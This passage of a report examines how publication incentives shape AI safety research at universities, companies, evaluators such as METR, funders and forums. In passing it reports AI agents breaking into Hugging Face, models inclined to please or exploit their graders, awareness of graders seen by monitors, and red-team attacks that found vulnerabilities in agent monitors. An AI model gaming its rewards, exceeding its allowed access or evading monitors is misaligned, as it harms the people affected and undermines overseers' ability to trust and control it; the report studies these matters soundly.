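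Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind's published output had already fallen steeply between 2023 and 2024. Approval could have become stricter before the newspaper heard of it, or people could have had less time to write papers once they were working on Gemini, and the data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

Nolan reports that in early 2023 DeepMind was hiring about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left, and by the third quarter of 2026 only about two. The data firm behind these figures suggests that the publication rules made DeepMind less attractive. But rivals were also offering large sums of money, and 60% of the people who left in the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Many of them presumably left for reasons other than academic freedom.

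The best-known dispute at OpenAI is over economic research. Wired reported that the company had become more guarded about publishing bad news, such as how many jobs AI might replace, and that at least two employees had left over it (cited in Gizmodo, *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*). One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the economic research team was under pressure to act as a "de facto advocacy arm" (eWeek, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*). OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope (beSpacific, *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*). Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems (Particle.news).

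Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research, left in 2024 partly because the limits on publishing had "become too much". He said so many people now reviewed the company's output, from so many angles, that it was hard to publish on important topics. That describes a slow, cautious bureaucracy more than deliberate suppression, but either could lead a researcher to avoid a sensitive question.

The July 2026 study on OpenAI's own website is evidence against a general ban on unwelcome findings. It reported that one of the company's models had become more inclined to please its grader. However, the model was a version of o3 without safety training, and OpenAI had newer models by then. A company might find it harder to approve the same result about a model it was about to sell.

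### What papers leave out

Secrecy affects some topics more than others. Delaney and colleagues think that companies can publish interpretability research with little risk, whereas a paper on how a safeguard works may help people get round it. A count of papers would then overstate how important interpretability is in a company's work and understate the importance of robustness. Research that makes models both safer and more capable may also stay private, because competitors could copy it. Sometimes researchers solve a problem and move on to other work without writing a paper.

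Counts also miss public work. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at DeepMind, checked the mapping's data and estimated that it had missed about half of the company's interpretability papers. Adding the five papers Conmy listed in the comments on Stein-Perlman's post would raise interpretability's share from 24% to 28%. Delaney declined to add them because correcting the list for one company would make the comparison less consistent. Conmy also pointed to forum posts as substantial as some short Anthropic updates, which the mapping had included because Anthropic called them papers on its website.

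*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* has a similar problem in its 2026 count. It classified 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers by their titles, and found that safety's share of posts was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. But Anthropic may have been posting more about its products. If a company published ten safety posts a year and increased its other posts from ten to thirty, safety's share would fall from 50% to 25% without anyone doing less safety research.

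Some of the most useful evidence is in system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models to describe their tests and safeguards. Strauss and colleagues left these out of their count, but Højmark and colleagues cite two of Anthropic's for findings close to their own. In one, a monitor that read the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes sampled. In the other, the model increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its training environment for reward. Such findings are easier to act on in a system card than in a general paper, because the card is about a particular model that people can use.

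System cards have weaknesses of their own. The company chooses which tests to report, and no journal or conference has to approve the methods. Staff also have to write the cards on the launch schedule. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its release that year. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in 2026 and argued that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

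Outsiders may learn even less about models that a company has not launched. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI worry that some internal models are too dangerous to release. Research on those models could inform some of the most important decisions in the field, but the companies control who sees it. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that they have also sought a say over what outside evaluators may publish.

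## What do nonprofits, government institutes, forums and funders reward?

A researcher who leaves a university for a nonprofit or a government institute no longer has to impress a tenure committee, but does have to satisfy donors, officials, companies that control access to their models, or readers of online forums. Most of the evidence about what these groups reward comes from organisations' descriptions of their own work and from individuals' accounts. This evidence is better at showing what the groups say they value than which projects they turn down.

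### Reports for people with a decision to make

METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, aims to inform the public about what the models can do and what risks they pose. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Much of its work consists of reports on a single company, model or incident, which it posts on its own website without waiting for peer review.

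Publishing without conference review saves time. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Updates*, METR published an investigation on 26 August and posted its president's written testimony to the US Senate about the incident on 30 September. Conference reviewers would have needed most of those five weeks just to read and score the investigation.

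Apollo Research, the safety lab that worked with OpenAI on scheming, also writes for officials. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts scenarios in which people lose control of an AI by how severe the harm would be, how many people it would affect, and how hard it would be to interrupt. It draws on a literature review and is meant to help policymakers picture the range of possible outcomes. A conference reviewer might ask what is new about it, but an official would care more about whether the categories are useful.

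METR depends on donations. In *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), it announced its first large institutional grant and promised to help decision-makers understand and reduce the risks from specific AI systems. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months.

METR also describes its own progress in practical terms. One goal in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) is to assess regularly whether the AI industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. Progress on that goal includes a review of an Anthropic risk report and a pre-release assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

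These measures are much closer to decision relevance than a count of papers, but they could introduce their own bias. METR can assess an unreleased model only if the company cooperates, so its staff have a reason to stay on good terms with companies. That pressure does not determine all of METR's work. Its *Why donate?* also lists an experiment in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them, and METR needed no AI company's permission to run it.

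Requests for assessments can also crowd out slower work. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* reproduces a statement from someone at METR who felt the organisation had far too few resources for the pace of AI development. Staff were struggling, the person said, to do all the assessments that companies and governments wanted while also developing the science needed to assess risk. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, effort goes to the task with the greater reward, which may favour assessments that someone has requested and is waiting for.

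Some projects are harder to run outside a university. Interviewees told Bo and colleagues that nonprofits and companies often lack a formal system of ethics review, which hinders research with human participants. A manager at one nonprofit worked around this by funding fellowships for university students. An uplift study may therefore need a university even if it is meant for a company or regulator.

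### Are the evaluators independent?

METR had never accepted payment from a leading AI company for an evaluation, according to *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a METR fundraising post on an effective altruism forum. It also refuses donations from those companies' employees. But the companies give METR free access to models and tokens (the units by which they charge for model use), which it uses for both research and evaluations. METR also competes with them for staff.

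Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre where some company staff are also based. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

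METR's best defence is that it has published disagreements with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Earlier that year, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of another Anthropic report, and said it expected the company to revise the public version.

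These reviews show that METR is willing to criticise a company in public, but they don't show what an evaluator with fewer ties would have found. Companies also choose which evaluators get access. If they preferred lenient ones, an organisation known for harsh reviews could lose its access, much as a run of rejected papers can leave an academic without a job. Neither Gyges nor METR offers evidence that this has happened.

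### What access lets an evaluator say

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six team members have company equipment and office space, and can use much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without a veto from Anthropic, but Anthropic can require it to remove sensitive information in predefined categories, and Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories.

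OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could make a sound report useless to anyone deciding whether a model should be released. Each assessor also works within an agreed scope, which limits the research from the start.

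Some projects require access that only an AI company can grant, even if the researcher is a tenured professor with plenty of time. In 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Later that year, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

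But a company may want to keep more out of the report when an evaluator has seen more. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review published on 20 October, drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Under older terms, Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review. It redacted nothing, and its feedback led to only minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

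About two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This time METR had seen extensive private data. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. For this assessment, the company could redact any non-public information, not only the predefined categories it had described in October.

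METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot judge how well METR interpreted it. This limitation is serious because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Ordinary peer review would not have solved this, since reviewers would have needed the same access to the evidence as METR.

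*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation but was giving a personal view. In Cotra's experience, researchers at AI companies learn about their competitors' safety practices mainly from public documents, which seldom contain enough detail for them to copy those practices. Publishing evidence also lets outside scientists join the debate, and they gain less than company staff from developing AI quickly. It also lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

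Cotra also questions whether evaluators should spend much time verifying companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra thinks it would be more useful to form hypotheses about risk and look for new evidence, as scientists do. The Hugging Face report came close to this ideal. METR published a description of its methods, though not its prompts or code, and Cotra believes a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as the people who wrote them. The November assessment falls well short of that standard, mainly because of Anthropic's redactions.

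Reports outside the conference system can also be hard to compare. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that comparison is difficult when evaluators use inconsistent methods, and that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Research on tiny changes to images was narrow, but its results were easier to compare because everyone used the same rules.

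### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) is a good example of research for decision-makers. It warns that leading models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading that reasoning. A company could use this when deciding how much to let a model do unsupervised, and an official when drafting rules on monitoring. Both need to know whether a safeguard that companies already use is getting weaker, and the tests don't have to be original to show this, although NeurIPS reviewers weigh originality.

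We can learn little from a report like this about how the institute judges its own staff. Working for officials could encourage researchers to choose questions a minister can act on soon over those that may take ten years to answer. It could also give them the security to monitor a slow trend that would never yield a striking paper. We would need evidence about promotions and rejected projects to decide between these possibilities.

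Governments may soon have more influence over independent evaluators too. EconoTimes reports that by 15 December 2026 Anthropic aims to propose ways for governments to fund embedded evaluators, secure their access and protect their independence. Public money could make evaluators less dependent on companies' goodwill and on a few donors, but it would expose their budgets to changes of government.

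### One large funder

Philanthropic support for AI safety research is highly concentrated. In the classification of conference papers, 120 of the 2,328 safety papers acknowledged Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and only 10 acknowledged the next funder on the list. Coefficient Giving dominates among specialist funders but does not pay for most of the safety research at these conferences, since 120 papers are only about 5% of the total. The count may understate its influence, because people paid through a grant to their organisation do not always mention it in each paper.

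Funding concentration is easier to see in a single organisation's accounts. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from Coefficient Giving to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, totalling about $34.6 million from March 2025 to October 2026, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Repeated grants reward an organisation for continuing to convince the same funder that its work is useful. The list does not show what Epoch AI had to report in return, or whether it ever dropped an idea because it expected Coefficient Giving to dislike it.

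The number of funders matters most for unusual projects. Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of liking a proposal. With a single funder, the applicant's chance of support is 20%. With ten funders who judge independently, the chance that at least one says yes is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Real funders read the same forums and consult the same experts, so the advantage of having ten funders is smaller than this. A dominant funder has some advantages too. It can look at the whole research portfolio and pay for what conferences neglect, or offer long grants like those at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Whether it does so depends on the judgement of a few people.

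Funders also influence research before anyone applies. Bo and colleagues argue that a call for proposals on technical topics shows researchers which methods a funder values, and so discourages them from proposing studies with human participants. Their examples are OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the UK institute's Alignment Project, which both concentrated on technical alignment. The argument is reasonable, but they did not test it by comparing proposals under different calls. One interviewee who helps review grant applications saw funders becoming more open to social research.

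### Training programmes

Many people enter the field through short training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. A newcomer with no record in AI safety can show a paper to any employer, and a programme can count its participants' papers when it asks for more money. If employers and funders rely on papers as evidence, participants have a reason to choose projects they can finish and write up within a few months.

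MATS participants clearly publish, since the programme topped the classification's list of safety organisations, but that does not mean their papers got them jobs. The strongest participants may be more likely both to publish and to be hired, and employers may care more about a mentor's recommendation. A useful test would take participants whom mentors rated equally and compare those whose papers a conference accepted with those whose papers it rejected, since these decisions depend partly on luck.

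Bo and colleagues think fellowships at nonprofits and companies train junior researchers effectively but have inherited the field's narrow range of methods. They suggest adding places for people who want to study how humans use AI. These fellowships might also need to be longer, because a fellow would struggle to recruit participants, get ethical approval and run such a study in the time it takes to test a new benchmark.

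### Forums and the dispute over standards

AI safety researchers also publish on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where readers vote on posts and discuss them in comments. Authors don't need a reviewer's approval and can get a response within hours. Some people in the field prefer this to the academic system. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees suspected that AI safety researchers are prejudiced against universities because they believe much of the good work was done elsewhere.

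Researchers on these forums have argued about whether their standards are too low. In the comments on a new professor's reflections on their first year, one participant complained that a fast-growing field without agreed measures of quality gives status to whoever publishes quickly and claims a lot. That rewards people for announcing new research directions, inventing terms, producing mathematics that looks impressive but is too remote from the problem to support a useful conclusion, and offering philosophical insights that nobody tests. Approval from established alignment researchers can then take the place of evidence.

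The same person thought the community's belief that no research question matters more than AI safety might be a safeguard. People who believe this may be reluctant to draw attention away from better work just to advance their careers. But sincerity is only a partial protection. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, careless methods spread even though the laboratories never responded to incentives.

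Others defended the forums as a place for early and conceptual work. One participant thought computer scientists were too dismissive of speculative ideas, most of which will be wrong but some of which others can build on. Another pointed out that everyone can see the progress a rigorous field has made, but not the ideas its standards kept people from pursuing.

The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. One participant proposed that a post about a highly novel idea need not be rigorous at first, because its purpose is to find out whether the idea is promising and where readers get confused. In this view, definitions or experiments become necessary once there is a large literature in which people keep misunderstanding one another. Another participant suggested requiring rigour in half of a researcher's publications. Several also distinguished rigour from clarity, since an essay can be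 clear without a proof or an experiment. These are opinions from people with a stake in the forums' reputation, none of whom measured how often weak posts succeed or good ones go unnoticed.

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to these forums, raised a different worry in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Company leaders and policymakers can easily understand some problems, which Dai calls "legible", and are unlikely to allow the release of a powerful AI until these are solved. Other problems are obscure or hard to explain, so leaders may go ahead without noticing that they remain unsolved. Dai argued that solving a legible problem can therefore bring the release forward and leave less time for the obscure ones. Working on the obscure problems, or making them easier to understand, does not have this drawback.

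If Dai is right, judging research by its decision relevance can mislead much as counting papers can. An evaluator who answers the questions officials already ask will please both officials and donors, while problems officials have never considered get no attention. The first researcher to explain such a problem may change no decision that year but make later research on it relevant.

The argument holds only if leaders wait for solutions to the problems they understand. If competition pushes them to release models anyway, solving those problems does little to speed up the release and could prevent a great deal of harm. Dai's distinction is also hard to use when choosing between projects, since some problems are difficult to explain only because the person describing them is confused. A funder who hears a hard-to-explain proposal has to decide whether it is ahead of its time or wrong, and may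 have only the opinions of a few trusted insiders to judge by.

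## How much of the gap is due to publication incentives?

One criticism of universities is that they produce too little decision-relevant safety work because committees count papers. This is true only if such work is in short supply, universities are responsible for part of the shortage, and the same researchers, with the same skills, equipment and interests, would choose different projects if nobody counted their papers. Expert surveys and counts of topics provide some evidence of a shortage, but there is almost no direct evidence on what researchers would do if their papers weren't counted.

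The nearest substitute for an experiment is to compare workplaces. If judging researchers by their paper counts keeps them away from a topic, that topic should be rarer where careers depend on papers than where they don't. If it is rare in both kinds of workplace, something else is probably discouraging work on it.

### Conferences and companies side by side

The conference figures below come from the classification in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, and the company figures from Delaney and colleagues.

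| Topic | Share of conference safety papers, 2019–2026 | Share of company safety papers, January 2022–July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 2.4% | 11% |
| Interpretability | 28.2% | 24% |
| Robustness | 12.8% | 13% |
| Multi-agent safety | 1.9% | 0% |
| Model organisms | 0.2% | 1% |
| Control | 0.4% | 0% |

Evaluations fit the incentive account best. The company category is broader than the conference one because it includes tests of whether a model is inclined to do harm as well as whether it is able to. Adding conference papers on scheming and deception makes the comparison fairer, but the conference share rises only to 3.8%. At that rate, about three of the 80 company papers would be on evaluations, but nine were. But companies also have unreleased models to test and promises to regulators to keep, so they would probably publish more evaluations even if universities stopped counting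 papers.

Publication incentives explain the popularity of interpretability and robustness less well. Both are easy to turn into conference papers, so if counting papers explained their popularity, they should make up a much smaller share of research at companies than in academia. The shares are similar, but the company figures leave out unpublished work, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

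Research on model organisms and multi-agent safety is rare at both companies and universities. Companies may avoid model organisms because they could bring bad publicity. On multi-agent safety, Delaney and colleagues point out that when several companies' AI systems cause harm together, it may be unclear whom to blame, which weakens each company's incentive to prevent it. Companies might also have to share trade secrets to test their systems together, or worry about competition law. None of this applies to universities, yet they have not made up for the shortage. Universities' practice of counting papers could be the reason, but then unrelated incentives at companies and universities would have to produce the same shortage.

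The numbers are too small to conclude much more. If companies published on multi-agent safety at the conference rate, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that a set of 80 papers contained none on the topic. The 1% for model organisms is a single paper.

The periods barely overlap either, because three-quarters of the conference papers appeared in 2025 or 2026, after the company count had ended. Not all of the conference papers are university papers. Google DeepMind researchers contributed to 107 of them, OpenAI researchers to 74 and Anthropic researchers to 51, so these three companies were involved in up to a tenth of the total.

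In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) provide a second classification of conference papers, covering 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, close to the rise from 0.7% to 6.1% in the other classification. The overall growth therefore doesn't depend much on who defines safety, though the shares of individual topics might.

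Silva and Oduro also found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, which usually take less work than studies with people. We would expect this from researchers who need to publish quickly. But only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Strauss and colleagues found that ethics and bias research on generative AI comes mainly from universities, where researchers also need publications. Pressure to publish therefore cannot by itself explain why so few safety papers mention these harms. Reviewers' preferences in each field probably have an effect too. In Silva and Oduro's data, three ethics conferences published only 2.5% of all papers but 55% of those focused on race.

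### Access, supervisors and interests

Many university researchers could not do some projects even if nobody counted their papers. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research in 2021, and Google spent that much on DeepMind alone. By 2024, industry was producing 90% of notable AI models.

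Strauss and colleagues used two AI models to estimate that only about 15–35% of papers on testing and evaluation dealt substantively with systems already in use. Universities and companies did roughly equal amounts of this work. Universities lack records of how people use the models, but companies have those records, so they must have other reasons for publishing so little on systems in use.

Limited access doesn't fully explain the gap. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* notes that less than a decade ago, a university laboratory could afford the handful of graphics processors needed to train a language model. OpenAI nevertheless made the breakthrough that led to GPT. Model organisms are another example, because outsiders don't need a company's permission to study the replica that Sheshadri and colleagues released. Limited access alone therefore can't easily explain why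 model organisms are scarce at conferences.

A funder could separate the effect of access from that of publication incentives by offering computing power and access to unreleased models to randomly chosen applicants from universities, who would still need to publish. If the recipients took up evaluations that the unsuccessful applicants did not, lack of access had been an obstacle. It probably had not been one if they used the resources for the same kinds of papers as before.

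Supervisors' expertise could matter as much as either. A student whose adviser has spent ten years on image classifiers will find it easier to get help with that topic. In forum debates about universities, one researcher complained that most safety students had advisers with little useful to say about controlling very advanced AI. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* expected students to get better mentoring in universities than in nonprofits, but mostly on irrelevant problems. Training programmes offer a way to test the effect of mentoring, because a doctoral student who spends a few months with an outside mentor and then returns to the same department still needs papers. If such students changed topics more often than applicants who narrowly missed a place, that would be evidence that mentoring makes a difference.

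Researchers may also choose problems because they enjoy them. Strauss and colleagues attribute part of the companies' emphasis on models' possible autonomy to a philosophy concerned with existential risk, which has also spread to some university centres. Even if professors kept the same topics after getting tenure, this would not rule out an effect of publication incentives, because counting papers can also work by selection, as in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation. If hiring committees favour long publication lists, people who love quick, tidy problems will get more of the jobs and will have no wish to change topics afterwards. To detect this, we would have to ask new students what they want to study, then follow those who leave as well as those who stay.

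### New topics and missing papers

Some topics may be rare because they are new. In September 2024, Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper explicitly framed as control research, so it is not surprising that they found none from the companies. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 22 outputs on control for 2025 alone. It also lists 17 on what it describes as a new line of research, emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave much more widely.

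Both examples show that researchers can move into a topic quickly. If a topic is rare because it is new, its share of papers should rise within a few years of the first influential one. If it is rare because of publication incentives, its share should stay low even after the topic is well known, at least where papers count most. The conference classification data are public, so anyone could plot each topic's share by year and compare university-led papers with the rest.

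Other topics may look rare at conferences because work on them appears elsewhere. Conference papers on interpretability outnumber those on dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception by about seven to one. The *Shallow Review*, which covers preprints and forum posts, lists about 200 outputs in its interpretability section and about 100 on testing models for particular abilities, situational awareness, deception and similar traits, a ratio of two to one. The comparison is rough because the review uses broader categories and covers a single year, and its editors spent only about two hours on each entry. Still, it suggests that counting only conference papers exaggerates the imbalance. The review may exaggerate it too, because its editors say they mostly capture "things you can write a paper on already".

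Publication incentives could explain why this work appears elsewhere. A researcher may post an evaluation on a forum because a conference rejected it, or because a company needs the result next week. Submission records would help distinguish these cases, especially if researchers also disclosed projects they never submitted because they expected rejection.

Secrecy mainly affects the company figures, because universities have fewer secrets to protect, though some hold back results that could help an attacker. Outside assessors who already have access to a company could count its internal safety projects and its papers by topic, then compare the two. If secrecy explains the apparent gaps, the unpublished projects should be concentrated in the topics that seem neglected.

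### How much do universities contribute?

People also disagree about whether academic research helps much with AI safety. In 2020 Gavin Leech, who later worked on the *Shallow Review*, estimated how much academics might contribute to the safety of very advanced AI without trying to. Someone who makes image classifiers more reliable, for example, may develop methods that later help to control a more powerful system.

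Leech began with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. The share of their work relevant to very advanced AI was, in slightly rearranged form,

relevant share = (c × p + s) × q

Here c is the share of AI work that makes systems more capable, and p is the fraction of that work that also helps with near-term safety. Similarly, s is the share of work directly on near-term safety, and q is the fraction of near-term safety work that carries over to very advanced AI. Leech assumed that this work was 80% less useful per unit than research aimed at the problem.

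Suppose there are 90,000 academics, with c = 0.9, p = 0.05, s = 0.02 and q = 0.1. The relevant share is then 0.65%, or 585 people. After the 80% discount, they contribute as much as 117 dedicated researchers. Leech cited a review of the field that included about 110 dedicated AI researchers, so on these invented percentages the two groups contribute about equally. Leech reached a similar conclusion, but with a very wide range of uncertainty.

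Most critics accepted that academia was large but objected to the discount. One thought that dedicated researchers did about 70% of the valuable work, which in this example implies a discount of about 92%. Another was unsure whether working without the right goal made research 10% or 98% less useful. The academics would be equivalent to 527 dedicated researchers at a 10% discount and 12 at 98%. Others pointed out that much of the work also makes AI more capable, so its net effect on safety could be small or negative.

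Leech ignored several advantages of universities, including their experienced supervisors and their influence on students and policy. The estimate also doesn't compare universities with other workplaces. Leech thought perhaps a third of dedicated safety research took place in universities, but counted that share only as dedicated work to avoid counting it twice. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether researchers need to aim at a problem to help solve it.

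Readers of the mapping by Delaney and colleagues raised a similar question about companies. One suspected that researchers outside the companies had published more papers on unlearning alone than the companies had on all safety topics. Another thought that outside research had probably done more for safety in total. Outside research includes work by nonprofits, though, and neither reader tried to measure how much universities contributed.

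Even a reliable estimate of what universities contribute would not measure how much useful work is lost because committees count papers. Universities could be doing a great deal of useful work and still do far more if committees judged research differently.

### Is it true that "you cannot publish that"?

Critics of universities say that academics choose subproblems they can solve quickly. Interpretability doesn't fit this argument well. One commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* said that working out how models work internally had been a well-defined problem for at least two years, yet much of the progress had come from Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic. The post's author replied that academics had invented SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for explaining a model's individual predictions.

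Interpretability has since become the largest safety topic at the leading conferences. If academics simply chose the topics that were easiest to write papers on, we might have expected them to lead this work from the start. Perhaps they were waiting for others to show that it would produce papers, which would be sensible for anyone who could not risk a failed project.

The post's author accepted that some academics would pursue the measure instead of the problem, but thought this would still be an improvement because safety researchers were struggling to measure progress at all. Scientists also usually solve hard problems by breaking them into smaller ones.

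In a separate forum discussion, a researcher who had published safety work said that people often claimed "you cannot publish" on a certain topic and were rarely right. Explaining the idea and justifying the claims took more effort when the topic was unfamiliar, but the researcher thought the effort was worthwhile because other machine-learning researchers could then build on the work, and because it is hard to tell without rigour whether a project is making progress. The researcher also thought that the field undervalued careful tests of existing systems.

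Another forum user could not imagine how a student would publish enough to fill a dissertation on aligning a fully autonomous AI with the interests of all humanity. The two views are compatible. A good paper on an awkward topic may well be publishable. But if it takes three times as long to write, a student who needs several papers to graduate may avoid the topic, even though the extra effort can make the research better.

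Some projects also become publishable only after the author changes what the paper is about. For example, one researcher interviewed by Majumdar and colleagues put fieldwork into a methods paper.

### A study that could separate the explanations

Tenure is a useful test because it makes a professor's job secure while usually leaving their laboratory, students and computers the same. Moving to a company changes incentives, colleagues, equipment and secrecy rules at once. A feasible study could follow university safety researchers for several years before and after tenure, and compare them with similar researchers whose job security did not change. It could start from the public list of conference safety papers and add reports, software and forum posts from each person's CV.

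Earlier research on tenure measured novelty, which is a poor substitute for decision relevance. This study could instead ask people who make decisions about releases, funding and regulation to read a short description of each project, with the author, date and venue removed. They would name a decision that the project could change and say what result would change it. Interviews could add projects that researchers abandoned or never published.

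The study would need a lot of people. Suppose the share of a researcher's projects that are decision-relevant typically changes by a different amount for each person, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of d points at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group would have to be about

n = 2 × (2.8 × 30 / d)²

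Detecting a difference of 10 points would require about 140 people in each group, and detecting a difference of 5 points would require about 560. Tripodi and colleagues found that novelty rose by 1.6 points after tenure, and detecting an effect that small would require about 5,500 people in each group. A study of AI safety could therefore detect a large effect of tenure but would probably miss a small one.

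Tenure also removes only some of the pressure, because professors still need grants and their students still need papers. The study should therefore include people who move between workplaces. Strauss and colleagues note that academics constantly move to company laboratories and back. Moves from universities to nonprofits that lack special access to models would be especially informative, because they change how people are judged more than what they can study. Researchers often move because they already want to work on something new, so the study would have to check whether their topics had begun to change before they moved.

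If people took on more slow, decision-relevant projects after getting tenure or moving to such a nonprofit, publication incentives would be a likely cause, particularly if the projects needed no special access. If their choices changed only when they joined a company, access or the company's priorities would be a more likely cause. No change would suggest that interests or skills mattered more, although earlier hiring committees might have selected for them.

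Doctoral students could provide a quicker test. ICLR publishes its reviewers' ratings, and luck helps decide which borderline papers it accepts. Among students who needed one more paper to graduate, researchers could compare those whose papers were narrowly accepted with those whose papers were narrowly rejected. The accepted students would have less need for another quick publication, but on average the two groups would have had similar supervisors, equipment and interests. If the accepted students then chose slower and more useful projects than the rejected students, that would be good evidence that the need for papers had been keeping them from such projects. If they wrote another paper much like the last one, it might only mean that success had encouraged them to repeat it.

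## What has been tried to change the incentives, and has it worked?

Universities, conferences and funders have already changed some of their rules. Some now ask researchers to submit fewer works, some read a few works closely instead of counting them all, some accept a study before its results exist, and some fund chosen topics. Hardly any of these reforms were designed with AI safety in mind. It is fairly easy to find out who has adopted a reform, but much harder to tell whether researchers did anything differently afterwards.

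### Asking universities for less

Britain has cut the number of outputs its national assessment requires. In 2014, each researcher a university entered normally had to submit four outputs from a six-year period, according to EdCentral. In 2021, everyone with research responsibilities submitted between one and five, and each unit had to average 2.5. The REF (2025) guidance for the 2029 exercise keeps that average, drops the individual minimum and covers eight years. A university therefore needs one output per full-time researcher every 3.2 years, compared with one every 1.5 years in 2014.

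The organisers had also planned to abolish the upper limit on outputs per person. Times Higher Education's *REF 2029* reported the Royal Historical Society's warning that this could concentrate research among a few "star performers". Times Higher Education's *REF 2029 downgrades research culture, restores five output limit* later reported that the limit of five had returned. In the guidance it is only an expectation, and a department may exceed it if it explains why. Even within the limit, ten people could supply all 50 outputs required from a department of 20. The other ten could spend years on slow projects, or their university could decide that it didn't need them.

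Other rules discourage thin papers, though they penalise repetition rather than splitting one study into several papers. The panel credits material shared by two outputs only once. A university can ask for a very large piece of work to count as two outputs, but if the panel refuses and the university has no reserve output, it gets an unclassified grade for the missing one.

The REF also accepts software, datasets and policy reports, as well as confidential reports to a company or government body if the sponsor lets the panel see them. A British university could get credit for a confidential evaluation of an unreleased model. Rerunning an existing test on a new model could delay its release, but might not qualify because the REF requires new insights and excludes some routine testing.

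It is unclear whether the lighter requirement has reduced the rush before deadlines, because Groen-Xu and colleagues' data end with the 2014 deadline, when the four-output rule still applied. Universities still pick their staff's best work, so a researcher with ten papers gives them more to choose from than one with three. Less pressure also has drawbacks. Groen-Xu told Queen Mary University of London that researchers with too much time may slack off or hesitate to abandon ambitious projects that have failed.

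### Limiting submissions

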